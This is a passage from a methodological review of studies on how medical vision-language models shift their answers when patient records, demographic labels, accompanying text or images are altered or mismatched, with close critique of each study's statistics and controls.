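The base record also affected some models before the researchers added any tag. InternVL-3.5-8B, for instance, detected 32.4% of the synthetic skin images from the image alone and 10.0% with the base record. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that ordinary patient information can help one model and hurt another. The information raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with dermatologists by 7.3 points on one of four measures and lowered Gemini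 3 Flash Preview's by 3.5 to 4.5 points on all four. Both models had the same prompt and output format. An audit should therefore compare each tag with the base record, as Chiu and colleagues did, because a comparison with the image alone would mix the tag's effect with that of the rest of the record.

### Whether the tag changed the description of the image

The visual verdict concerns only the image, so it should stay the same whatever the Source field contains. If only the final answer changes, the model may just have given the tag too much weight. If the visual verdict changes too, the model has also described the same pixels differently, which is an error however much weight the tag deserves.

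Chiu and colleagues calculated two rates for the cases where a tag turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. The verdict split rate is the share of these cases where the final answer and the visual verdict disagree after the change. The reasoning rewrite rate is the share where at least one of the five visual features changes from supporting one answer to supporting the opposite one, for example from "real" to "fake".

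On authentic images, the medical VLMs tended to have low verdict split rates, meaning that their visual verdicts usually changed along with their final answers. General and commercial models more often kept the visual verdict and changed only the conclusion. Larger models tended to have higher split rates and lower rewrite rates than smaller models of the same family, so their descriptions of the image were more stable even when their final answers changed. Medical training evidently did not keep a model's description of the image stable. A clinician who checked a medical model's explanation could find visual flaws listed for an authentic scan, which would make the wrong answer more convincing.

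The visual verdict is not fully independent evidence, because the model writes it after reading the record and giving its final answer, and may repeat that answer to stay consistent. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that only the image-only run is free of the record's influence. They put both verdicts in one response to see whether the tag altered the model's visual reasoning, which a run without the record can't show.

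The rewrite rate has a different weakness because it counts a change in any of five features. Suppose each feature independently switches sides in 5% of identical reruns. The probability that at least one switches is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though nothing in the record has changed.

### Reversals that happen by chance

The hospital tag hardly changed the average detection rate on synthetic images, but it produced harmful flip rates of 45.9% to 74.7% on those images. These rates are based on few cases, because the calculation includes only synthetic images that a model had detected with the base record. Chiu and colleagues note the small sample but still treat the reversals as a real effect of the tag.

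Chance alone could produce rates this high. A model that ignored both the image and the record and answered "fake" at random 10% of the time would get about 50 of 500 synthetic images right. If the auditor ran the same inputs again, the model would answer "real" to about 45 of those 50, a harmful flip rate of 90% even though nothing had changed. On 500 authentic images, the same model would get about 450 right and reverse about 45 of them, a rate of 10%. The rate is nine times higher on the synthetic images only because the model is rarely right about them.

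The benchmark models were probably less random than this, but only a repeat control could show how much of the 45.9% to 74.7% was due to chance. Chiu and colleagues do not report one, and they ran the models with their default settings, which often include random sampling.

Their confidence intervals don't solve the problem. The intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeats an analysis many times on randomly redrawn data. The researchers drew 17 models with replacement from the original 17, so some came up more than once and others not at all. For each model drawn, they redrew its cases the same way and recalculated the effect, then averaged the effects across models. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The interval therefore accounts for differences between models as well as between images, but it may be too narrow because the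 bootstrap treats two sizes of the same model as unrelated.

For a change in accuracy, an interval that excludes zero is good evidence of an effect, because random reversals in the two directions cancel on average. A harmful flip rate, however, can't be negative, and any randomness pushes it above zero. Even a model with no sensitivity to the tag would produce an interval above zero if its answers varied between runs. The right baseline is therefore the flip rate on identical reruns.

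Random variation can't plausibly explain the main result. MedGemma-27B correctly labelled 488 of the 500 authentic NIH radiographs when given the base record, and none when the record had the AI-edited tag. The smaller effects, including the high flip rates for the hospital tag, are much less certain.

Repeated runs of other medical tests suggest that chance reversals are common. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports five runs of an identical request asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for yes-or-no verdicts on home videos. Accuracy averaged 73.0%, with a 7.0-point gap between the best and worst runs. The verdicts can vary even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove random sampling. In a set of three runs, the model was right every time on only 26 of 43 videos.

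A model's average score can stay stable across repeated runs even when its scores on individual questions change. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same clinical questions gave average scores within about one point of each other, but any two runs gave different scores on about 17% to 20% of the multimodal questions. An auditor who changed one record field would therefore see roughly that share of scores change even if the edit had no effect.

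The amount of variation between repeated runs also depends on the model. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) measured agreement between three runs on 50 radiology cases with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.1 about 0. Each model therefore needs its own repeat control, because a single allowance for random variation would be too large for some models and too small for others.

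### Telling the model to ignore the field

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to disregard the Source field. Chiu and colleagues tried this alongside their own proposal, Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment (SAVC), which leaves the model unchanged and alters how it reaches a verdict. SAVC works in four steps:

1. A second model, GPT-5-mini, reads the record and picks out any field that could act as a shortcut. It needs no list of suspect fields in advance.
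2. The model under test judges the case with the original record and again with the suspect value replaced by "Unknown". If the verdict changes, SAVC treats the field as a confirmed shortcut.
3. The model judges the image alone and states how confident it is.
4. SAVC chooses the verdict. If it has confirmed a shortcut and the model is not highly confident about the image, it uses the verdict from the cleaned record. Otherwise it uses the image-only verdict.

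The researchers tested both remedies on cases that a model had judged correctly with the base record but incorrectly with a tag, so accuracy without a remedy is 0% by construction. They used the AI-edited tag for MedGemma-27B and the AI-preprocessed tag for Lingshu-7B.

| Model and dataset | Cases | Told to ignore the field | Image alone | SAVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, NIH-CXR14 | 488 | 17.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
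| MedGemma-27B, ISIC2019 | 500 | 1.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| MedGemma-27B, PediCXR | 198 | 28.3% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, NIH-CXR14 | 44 | 11.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Lingshu-7B, ISIC2019 | 93 | 15.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, PediCXR | 86 | 51.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The instruction to ignore the field mostly failed. With it, MedGemma-27B gave the correct answer in only 9 of 500 cases on the skin images. This is a warning for hospitals, because a line in the prompt is the easiest safeguard to add after a problem is found. Writing that line also requires knowing which field is causing the problem.

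The three case counts for MedGemma-27B in the SAVC test match counts of authentic images. On the NIH radiographs, 488 is exactly 97.6% of the 500 authentic images, the share the model labelled correctly before the tag reduced its score to zero. On the skin dataset, the count is the full 500. If the cases are all authentic, a program that always answered "real" would score 100%, slightly better than SAVC. The test therefore can't show that SAVC restores visual judgement, since returning the model to its default answer would do as well.

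Deleting the Source field would do at least as well on this measure, because that restores the base record, and the researchers selected only cases that the model had judged correctly with that record. SAVC's advantage is that it can find a suspect field without anyone naming it. GPT-5-mini consistently picked out the Source field, but that was the only field the researchers had planted, and its value openly described where the image came from.

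The selection also leaves out every case in which SAVC could do harm. For example, a synthetic image may carry a true AI-edited tag. If replacing that tag with "Unknown" changes the verdict from "fake" to "real", SAVC confirms the tag as a shortcut and stops using it. The verdict then depends mainly on the model's reading of the image, and many models miss most edits. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that SAVC neutralises confirmed shortcuts even when they are correct. Measuring the net effect would have required running SAVC on all the images, authentic and synthetic, with true and false tags.

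The AI-preprocessed tag had turned every one of these Lingshu-7B answers from right to wrong, but replacing the tag with "Unknown" changed the verdict in only 18% to 20% of them. When told to ignore the field, the model still answered 85% to 89% of the NIH and skin cases incorrectly, which suggests that most of those errors were stable. Chance may still explain part of the gap, since some of the original reversals might not recur on a second run. A Source field reading "Unknown" may also affect the model's answers much as the AI-preprocessed tag does. The confirmation step missed most of the cases it was supposed to catch, and Lingshu-7B's recovery came entirely from the image-only verdict.

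SAVC's preference for the image would be harmful in diagnosis. It discards the whole record whenever it fails to confirm a shortcut, and also when it confirms one but the model is highly confident about the image. It would therefore ignore the fever and blood test results that separate a likely pneumonia from an unlikely one. The confirmation step could also treat good evidence as a shortcut, because a white cell count that rightly changes the diagnosis passes the same test as a misleading tag. SAVC was designed for authenticity judgements, where the rest of the record is of little use, and it has no step for checking whether a field's influence is justified.

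### Changing the patient's race or sex

The same design can test whether a model treats patients differently because of a demographic label. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 705 panoramic dental radiographs with the same case description of a 42-year-old with private insurance and three weeks of intermittent discomfort in the back teeth. The researchers made ten versions of each case by combining five race or ethnicity labels with two sex labels. They added two controls, one with both fields marked "Not stated" and one without the fields. They ran three models on all 12 versions at a temperature of 0, which produced 25,380 responses. Age and insurance never varied, so the experiment doesn't test those fields.

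Compared with the "Not stated" version, adding a race and sex changed the diagnosis in 14.1% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 3.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The treatment plan changed in 2.0%, 9.0% and 4.0% respectively. These rates seem worrying for labels that have little bearing on what a dental radiograph shows. The two control versions put them in perspective, because neither contains any demographic information:

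| Model and output | Changed when race and sex were filled in | Changed when the "Not stated" fields were removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, invasiveness of treatment | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, confidence | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4, invasiveness of treatment | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4, confidence | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, invasiveness of treatment | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence | 9.7% | 9.2% |

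The last column is the number of images that Saravi and colleagues report as different, divided by 705. Removing two uninformative fields changed about as many answers as stating the patient's race and sex, and usually slightly more, so most of the individual changes can't count as evidence of demographic bias. They may reflect sensitivity to any prompt edit or variation between identical runs, and the experiment included no identical reruns to separate the two.

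Only the direction of the changes can provide evidence of an effect specific to demographics, since random variation should not consistently favour one group. Saravi and colleagues found such directional patterns. GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for patients labelled Hispanic than for those labelled White, by 0.052 of a step on a five-step scale. Claude gave patients labelled Black a worse prognosis by 0.055 of a step and patients labelled Asian a better one by 0.029. A shift of 0.052 is equivalent to about 5 in every 100 patients moving up one step. A dentist would not notice this difference in a single patient, but over many thousands of patients it could affect who has a tooth extracted.

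For GPT-5.4, and to a lesser extent Claude, entering "Not stated" gave systematically different results from omitting the field, so a placeholder is not automatically a neutral baseline for an audit. The same may be true of "Unknown" in SAVC, which would help explain why that replacement so rarely changed Lingshu-7B's verdict.

Saravi and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for accuracy, but their figures suggest that the models read the radiographs poorly. In the "Not stated" version, Gemini gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for 85.1% of the images. The dataset's expert annotators marked one in only 36.0%, so for at least 49% of the images Gemini named a problem that the annotators did not find. Claude diagnosed impacted teeth in 2.6% of the same images. A model that gives nearly everyone the same diagnosis will appear robust to changes in race.

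A second study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published teaching cases, each in eight versions, one for every combination of four race or ethnicity labels and two sexes. The models received the medical history with either the images or a written description of the findings. Each model diagnosed every version three times under each of three prompts, and radiologists judged the answers. With images, GPT-5 was right in 48.3% to 51.4% of cases, depending on the label and the prompt, and the other two models in 24.1% to 28.9%.

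Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models showed racial and sex bias, but their statistics don't strongly support this. They made 288 comparisons between groups and found 14 differences with a p-value below 0.05. If race and sex had no effect, about 5% of the comparisons, or 14.4, would be expected to fall below that threshold by chance. Of the 144 comparisons with images, 8 fell below it, when 7.2 would be expected. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they acknowledge that they may have overestimated the bias.

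They also suggest that asking a model to reason step by step may reduce bias, since none of the 96 comparisons under that prompt was significant. Chance would produce about five on average. However, the comparisons reuse the same cases and models, so significant results tend to cluster, which makes a count of zero weaker evidence than it appears.

Comparing group accuracy can also miss real effects. If a label causes a model to get ten more cases right and ten others wrong, accuracy is unchanged even though 20 patients got a different result. The three repeats in this study could have served as a repeat control for these case-by-case changes, but the published analysis compares only accuracy.

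In *MedQA-MM* (2026), adding a race or ethnicity label to the case of a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a dry cough changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis. The researchers published their clearest examples, so this case can't be used to estimate how often a label changes a diagnosis.

A demographic label may have more influence when the image provides little evidence. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested the extreme case by asking models about medical images that he never attached. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response for a 65-year-old white man who asked about a "skin mole", and changing the patient description changed the diagnoses. Associations this strong could also affect answers about blurred or ambiguous images, in which case tests on high-quality radiographs would understate the effect. An auditor who repeats the demographic swap on poor images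 also has to choose the diagnoses carefully, because some diseases are more common in certain groups. Horiuchi and colleagues concede that their design can't fully separate bias from a reasonable use of that fact.

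## Experiments with conflicting, irrelevant or wrong-patient context

Errors can involve whole documents as well as single fields. Software may attach one patient's report to another patient's radiograph, or a search tool may add old, irrelevant reports to the prompt. Researchers simulate these errors by swapping or adding whole documents, and some also check whether the model detects that its inputs don't belong together.

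### Radiographs with another patient's text

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLMs on 1,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, each with its accompanying text. Half were normal, and the other half each had exactly one of five abnormalities, most often pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The models answered yes or no to whether each case was abnormal, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

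The researchers tested each model on the original pairs, the text alone, the image alone and two kinds of mismatched pair. In the text swap, they kept the radiograph and replaced its text with that of a patient with the opposite label, so a normal radiograph might come with a description of pleural effusion. In the image swap, they kept the text and replaced the radiograph with one with the opposite label.

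| Model | Original pair | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The other four models scored between 0.66 and 0.79 on the original pairs, and none exceeded 0.34 after the text swap. Medical training helped only a little. MedGemma fell from 0.76 to 0.28, and its successor, MedGemma 1.5, from 0.79 to 0.26.

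Both swap columns show a preference for the text, although their scores look opposite. The image and the text disagree in both conditions, but the researchers counted the image's label as correct after the text swap and the text's label as correct after the image swap. GPT-5 therefore followed the text in about 82% of cases both times. If the researchers had scored the image swap by what the new radiograph showed, GPT-5's accuracy would have been about 0.18 in both conditions. Restrepo and colleagues describe the models as more robust to changes in the image than to changes in the text, but a score of 0.82 after an image swap means that the model usually gave the same answer even when the radiograph showed the opposite.

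The text-alone column indicates how little the image contributed. A model that ignored the radiograph would classify the swapped text as accurately as the original text. Gemini 3 Pro's text-alone accuracy is 0.83, so if it ignored the image, it would match the image's label in the remaining 0.17 of cases, and it did score 0.17. The same calculation predicts 0.17 for GPT-5, which scored 0.18, and 0.20 for Qwen2-VL, which scored 0.20. MedGemma used the image somewhat more, since its text-alone accuracy of 0.81 predicts 0.19 and it scored 0.28.

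Qwen2-VL and LLaVA performed at chance on this task with the image alone, so they could do better than guessing only by following the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could read the radiographs to some extent, with accuracies of 0.67 and 0.68, but their answers showed almost none of that ability once text was present.

### Whether following the text was a mistake

The answer depends on what the text contained, which the paper describes inconsistently. In one place it is a radiology report with findings and interpretation, and in another it is the reason for the examination and the clinical history.

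If the models received reports, the text was a radiologist's account of the image. A model that is right 67% of the time from the image should favor a source that is right 83% of the time, at least when nothing suggests a mix-up. The test would also be partly circular, because the labels follow the CheXpert scheme, in which a program extracts them from the radiologist's report. If the models received only the clinical history, favoring the text is harder to defend, because a history conveys a suspicion rather than a finding. The text-alone accuracy of 0.83 doesn't show which kind of text the models received, because it seems high for a bare reason for examination and low for a full report.

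The interpretation also depends on the question the models were asked. Restrepo and colleagues treat the image's label as the truth because the image is the primary evidence in radiology. But they present the task as disease phenotyping, in which staff or software assign diagnosis codes to a patient's record, and the text is legitimate evidence for that. The models did follow the text, but it is less certain that they gave it unreasonable weight. Whether or not that weight was reasonable, an answer that followed another patient's text would be wrong for the patient in the radiograph. The best response to such a case is to report the conflict, which the yes-or-no format did not allow.

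The experiment also has no swap between patients with the same label. Some image-swap experiments include this control, which separates the effect of using another patient's document from the effect of using a contradictory one.

The published harmful flip rates don't fit the published accuracies. The paper defines the rate in the usual way, as the share of initially correct cases that the model gets wrong after the text swap. Gemini 3 Pro was right in 83% of cases before the swap and 17% after it, so at least 66% of all cases must have gone from right to wrong. Dividing 0.66 by 0.83 gives a flip rate of at least about 0.80, but the paper reports 0.660, as if the researchers had divided by all cases. The same error can't explain GPT-5's reported rate of 0.619, because its accuracies imply a rate of at least 0.78, or at least 0.65 when dividing by all cases. The accuracies are safer to cite,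 and the flip rates probably understate the problem.

Restrepo and colleagues also tried prompting the models to give the image priority over the text, but this made no meaningful difference in either swap. Chiu and colleagues had a similar result when they told MedGemma-27B to ignore the Source field. These two experiments, which used different tasks, suggest that an instruction is a poor safeguard against misleading context.

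### Irrelevant earlier reports and changes of wording

A second experiment by Restrepo and colleagues kept the original pair and added up to five earlier reports to the prompt. GPT-5 wrote these reports, which covered a brain MRI, a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, an ultrasound of the wrist, an X-ray of the knee and an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. Each was dated 3 to 12 months before the current examination. If the current radiograph was abnormal, all the added reports were normal, and vice versa.

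The weaker models lost a lot of accuracy. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.79 with no earlier reports to 0.66 with five, MedGemma 1.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Janus-Pro fell from 0.70 to as low as 0.53. GPT-5 fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85. Their reported flip rates were at most 2.8% and 1.2%, respectively. Chance may account for much of that, particularly for GPT-5, which ran at its default temperature. The researchers report no repeat control.

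Unlike a knee X-ray report, which has no bearing on whether the lungs are clear, the contradictory report from an earlier chest X-ray is relevant, since an enlarged heart rarely returns to normal within a few months. Because the researchers report accuracy by the number of added reports, the reader can't tell how much of LLaVA's loss of accuracy came from the one report that a doctor might reasonably have considered. The test is also a worst case because every added report had to suggest the opposite of the current finding. In ordinary records, some old reports agree with the current finding, either by chance or because the disease is chronic.

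Restrepo and colleagues conclude that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative, but their own figures contradict this for the two strongest models. GPT-5 almost always followed text that the prompt presented as belonging to the current radiograph, and almost always disregarded reports that the prompt dated to earlier months. It evidently separated relevant from irrelevant documents quite well, so a hospital that tested it only with irrelevant history would have found it robust, even though it did not check whether the current text matched the image.

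The researchers also worded the same request in four ways: as a plain question, a role-play with step-by-step instructions, a formal consultation request and a checklist. They measured how well the answers agreed across wordings with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two sets of answers. In the swap experiment, kappa was 0.80 for Qwen2-VL, about 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Janus-Pro. With the earlier reports in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 reached about 0.95, while Llama 3.2 dropped from 0.55 to 0.28.

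A model can give highly consistent answers without using the image. Qwen2-VL was the most consistent model in the swap experiment but performed at chance on images alone. Its answers were stable because the text it relied on stayed the same when the wording changed.

Small differences in set-up can also change a score more than the effect being tested. MedGemma scored 0.76 on the original pairs in the swap experiment and 0.84 in the history experiment before the researchers added any history. The two experiments used slightly different templates and inputs, and the 8-point gap between them is twice the 4 points MedGemma lost when given five irrelevant reports. An auditor therefore has to settle on one template, ideally the one the hospital will use, before measuring anything else.

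### How the balance depends on the task

Text and images contributed more evenly in an older experiment. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, on 945 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each quiz has an image, a question ranging from a few words to a detailed history, and five possible answers. The model scored 37% with images alone, 48% with text alone and 63% with both. Adding the image to the text therefore raised the score by 15 points, whereas in the radiograph experiment it added nothing for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

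The quiz text helped the model more when it was longer. When the text was only "What is the diagnosis?", the model did as well with the image alone as with the image and text together. When the text was very detailed, the model did as well with the text alone as with both. Adding images to 69 long written cases from the same journal either made no difference or lowered the model's performance. People who answered the quizzes did no better on questions with longer text.

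The model often followed misleading text. Buckley and colleagues took the 348 quizzes that the model had answered correctly from the image alone and added a fictional colleague's suggestion of a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. A fictional patient history pointing to a wrong disease cut it to 6.8%. Accuracy would have fallen somewhat anyway, because the model's answers varied between runs and the test included only quizzes it had previously answered correctly. But the model picked the colleague's wrong answer in 68% of cases, far more often than random variation among five options could produce.

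In *Which Source Wins?*, a study outside medicine, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) measured how models shift between an image and a text as one becomes harder to read. They gave a model either a picture of one arithmetic problem with the plain text of another, or a chart with a written report that supported a different answer to the same question. They then blurred the image or garbled the text, one at a time, and tracked the relative probability the model gave to each source's answer.

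Five of six open-weight models moved away from garbled text more than from blurred images on the arithmetic problems, but all six moved away from blurred images more on the charts. In Qwen2-VL-2B, heavy blurring of the arithmetic picture moved the typical preference by 0.06 (in log-probability per unit of the answer), while heavy garbling of the text moved it by 1.19. On the charts, blurring moved it by 2.96 and garbling by 1.69. The reversal remained when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy, and when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables. The answers GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash gave on the charts showed the same pattern.

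These figures describe shifts in preference and don't establish which source a model follows when both are clear. The cause of the reversal is also unknown, because the two sets differ in task, image type and how the conflict arises. The figures are still evidence against the idea that a model relies on text to a fixed degree. A result from chest radiographs with reports therefore can't replace a test on skin photographs with laboratory values, even for the same model.

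### Noticing that the image and the record do not belong together

A model that recognised a wrong-patient pairing could stop and ask for a check, however much weight it normally gives to text. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, tested whether models notice a mismatch, using 203 orthopaedic cases from eight hospitals in which they replaced the images with ones of a different body part. A knee injury might come with a shoulder MRI, for example. They asked each model for a diagnosis and its reasoning, and counted a success only if the model pointed out the contradiction.

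Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the most mismatches, 71 of 203 (35.0%). Llama-3.2-Vision detected 15.3%, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. In a typical failure, a model described a torn knee ligament when the image showed a shoulder.

Newer models have replaced all of these and may do much better. The design is useful because the models got no warning that something might be wrong, just as they would get none in a real hospital mix-up. But it didn't measure how often the same models would report a mismatch in correctly paired cases, so a model that reported a mismatch in every case would score 100%.

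A wrong body part is also the easiest mismatch to see. If two men in their sixties each have a chest radiograph and the hospital swaps their records, the images may contain nothing that contradicts the wrong record. Visual skill can't reveal the swap in that case, but software can check for it by comparing the patient identifiers in the image header with those in the record.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) report false alarms as their main finding in *MedObvious*, a benchmark of 1,880 tasks. Each task shows a grid of four or nine medical images, and the model has to find the one that doesn't fit or recognise that all of them do. The odd image may be upside down, show another body part or come from another type of scanner. In 705 of the tasks nothing is wrong. The benchmark tests whether images are consistent with each other, not with a patient's record, but a model that fails at this is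 unlikely to be reliable at checking whether an image matches a record.

The best of 17 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, against 88.4% for a human expert. Several models usually reported an odd image even when there was none. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 68.9% of the grids with an odd image but only 2.9% of the consistent ones. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 75.4% and 25.6%, and the human expert 89.4% and 95.7%. The commercial models in this test were older or smaller versions, so these rates may also be out of date.

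Rates like these would make a checking tool useless even if it caught most errors. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 studies have the wrong record, and that a model has the same detection and false-alarm rates for these errors as Gemini-2.0-Flash had for odd images. It would flag about 8 of the 10, but also about 7,400 of the 9,990 correct studies, so staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

The question format also changed the results. MedGemma 1.5 was right 86.1% of the time when it stated the position of the odd image in its own words and 23.6% of the time when it chose the position from a list of options. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend testing several formats. For an audit, the format the hospital will use matters most.

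### When context changes the description of the image

Context that belongs with the image can improve a model's advice. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) paired real photographs of skin conditions with synthetic patient records and simulated conversations in which a patient asks a model for advice. Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also scored each conversation from 1 to 5, using rules that the researchers had tuned to clinicians' ratings of 35 conversations. The safety score measured whether the advice would get the patient to appropriate care in time.

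In tests of four models, removing the record lowered the safety score by 0.23 on average (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32), and removing the photograph lowered it by 0.18 (0.08 to 0.27). The photograph's effect would have been larger if the simulated patient had not still described the skin in words. The record's effect may be inflated, because the judges could see the record and the scoring rules penalise a model for missing relevant facts in it, which a model that never received the record had little chance to mention.

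Another score in the benchmark mostly measures how well the model describes what the photograph shows. Removing the record changed this score by only 0.01, which is what we would expect if the model correctly used the record for its advice but not for its description. But Xenochristou and colleagues had a model choose the best-fitting record for each photograph, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when the record points to the wrong disease. They also note that their synthetic records lack the noise and contradictions of real ones.

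In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested misleading context using a second image instead of a patient record. They chose 40 real chest radiographs, each suggesting a particular condition, and generated two photographs of the same fictional person for each radiograph. The matching photograph shows a sign of the condition, while the mismatching one shows something similar but harmless or unrelated. For example, a radiograph that suggests chickenpox pneumonia has one photograph showing crusted blisters and another showing ordinary pimples. Clinicians checked every image.

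Three of the most advanced models of 2026 described each photograph alone and then together with the radiograph. For the pair, the models were told that both images came from the same patient. They were also told to describe only what was visible in the photograph, then state separately what the two images might suggest. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored only the description of the photograph.

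| Model | Missed signs, matching photographs: alone → with radiograph | False findings, mismatching photographs: alone → with radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.5% → 12.5% | 25.0% → 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.0% → 2.5% | 37.5% → 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.5% → 2.5% | 35.0% → 45.0% |

A matching radiograph improved the model's reading of a photograph, but a mismatched one made it worse. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, from the photograph alone, but described it as bruising on the flank when the photograph came with a radiograph suggesting an injury. In another case, it recognised pale-yellow nail polish, but after seeing a radiograph with fluid around the lungs, it reported thickened, discoloured nails. Those nail changes and the fluid would together suggest yellow nail syndrome.

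The rise in false findings was statistically significant for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (p = 0.02 each) and for the three models together, but not for Gemini 4 Argon alone (p = 0.22). Banerjee and colleagues do not report rerunning the models on identical inputs, so some answers may have changed by chance, but random reversals would not consistently increase false findings.

The improvement on matching photographs does not necessarily mean that the radiograph helped the models read them better. With the radiograph, the models missed fewer real signs but reported more false ones, as would happen if they became more willing to report any sign that fits the radiograph. Balanced accuracy, calculated from both kinds of error, fell from 76% without the radiograph to 70% with it for GPT-6 Astra, from 74% to 71% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 79% to 76% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences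 are uncertain with 40 photographs of each kind, but they provide no evidence that the radiograph helped any of the models distinguish real signs from lookalikes.

These errors are easier to judge than those in the chest radiograph experiment. Fluid around the lungs can make yellow nail syndrome more likely, but the photograph still shows nail polish, so its description should have stayed the same however reliable the context was. Chiu and colleagues found that older models, tested on forgery detection, often changed their account of an image's visual features when a tag changed. This result extends that finding to current models and clinical signs.

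Banerjee and colleagues designed the mismatching photographs to be confusing, so the rates don't predict how often such errors would occur in a clinic. They did not pair the photographs with a normal radiograph, which would have shown whether false findings increase with any second image or only with one that suggests a disease. The experiment also doesn't establish how strongly a patient record would affect the description. The effect could well be larger, because a referral note can name a disease that a radiograph would only suggest. An auditor could measure this effect with the same photographs by replacing the radiograph with a short note that names either the matching disease or an unrelated one.

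## Experiments that change or remove the image

A model whose answer stays the same when the record changes may be reading the image carefully, or it may be ignoring both inputs. For example, a model that answered "yes" to every question would have a harmful flip rate of zero under any change to the record. To find out whether a model uses the image at all, an auditor needs to keep the text fixed and change the image.

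### Swapping one radiograph for another

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to eight systems with public weights, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Five are VLMs, three general (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B) and two medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). The other three are reference points. Two of them, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question, so their scores show how well a system can do without an image. The third, a classifier built on RAD-DINO, a network that encodes radiographs, received only the image.

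In 1,852 of the questions, the researchers asked whether a named finding, such as pneumonia, was present. In the other 696, they quoted a sentence from a radiology report, usually with a planted error, and asked whether it described the image.

The researchers made two swaps for each finding question. In the same-label swap, they replaced the radiograph with one from another patient who had the same label for that finding, so the correct answer stayed the same. In the opposite-label swap, the other patient had the opposite label, so the correct answer reversed. The same-label swap shows how often answers change merely because the radiograph comes from a different patient, a control that the experiment by Restrepo and colleagues lacked.

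Three rates summarise the results. All of them cover only the questions that a system answered correctly with the original image:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage of correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), the extra share of answers that change when the label changes too.

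MedGemma-1.5-4B, for example, answered 1,249 finding questions correctly. It changed 53.5% of those answers under the opposite-label swap. Its UAR was 76.1%, so it changed 23.9% under the same-label swap. Its SSP is the difference between 53.5% and 23.9%, which is 29.6 percentage points.

A system that read every image correctly would have an OFR of 100% and an SSP of 100 points. A system that ignored the image would score zero on both. A system that answered by tossing a coin would change half its answers under either swap, so its OFR would be 50%, close to MedGemma's, but its SSP would be zero. An auditor who ran only the opposite-label swap therefore could not distinguish MedGemma from random guessing.

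| System | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | SSP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 | Uses image |
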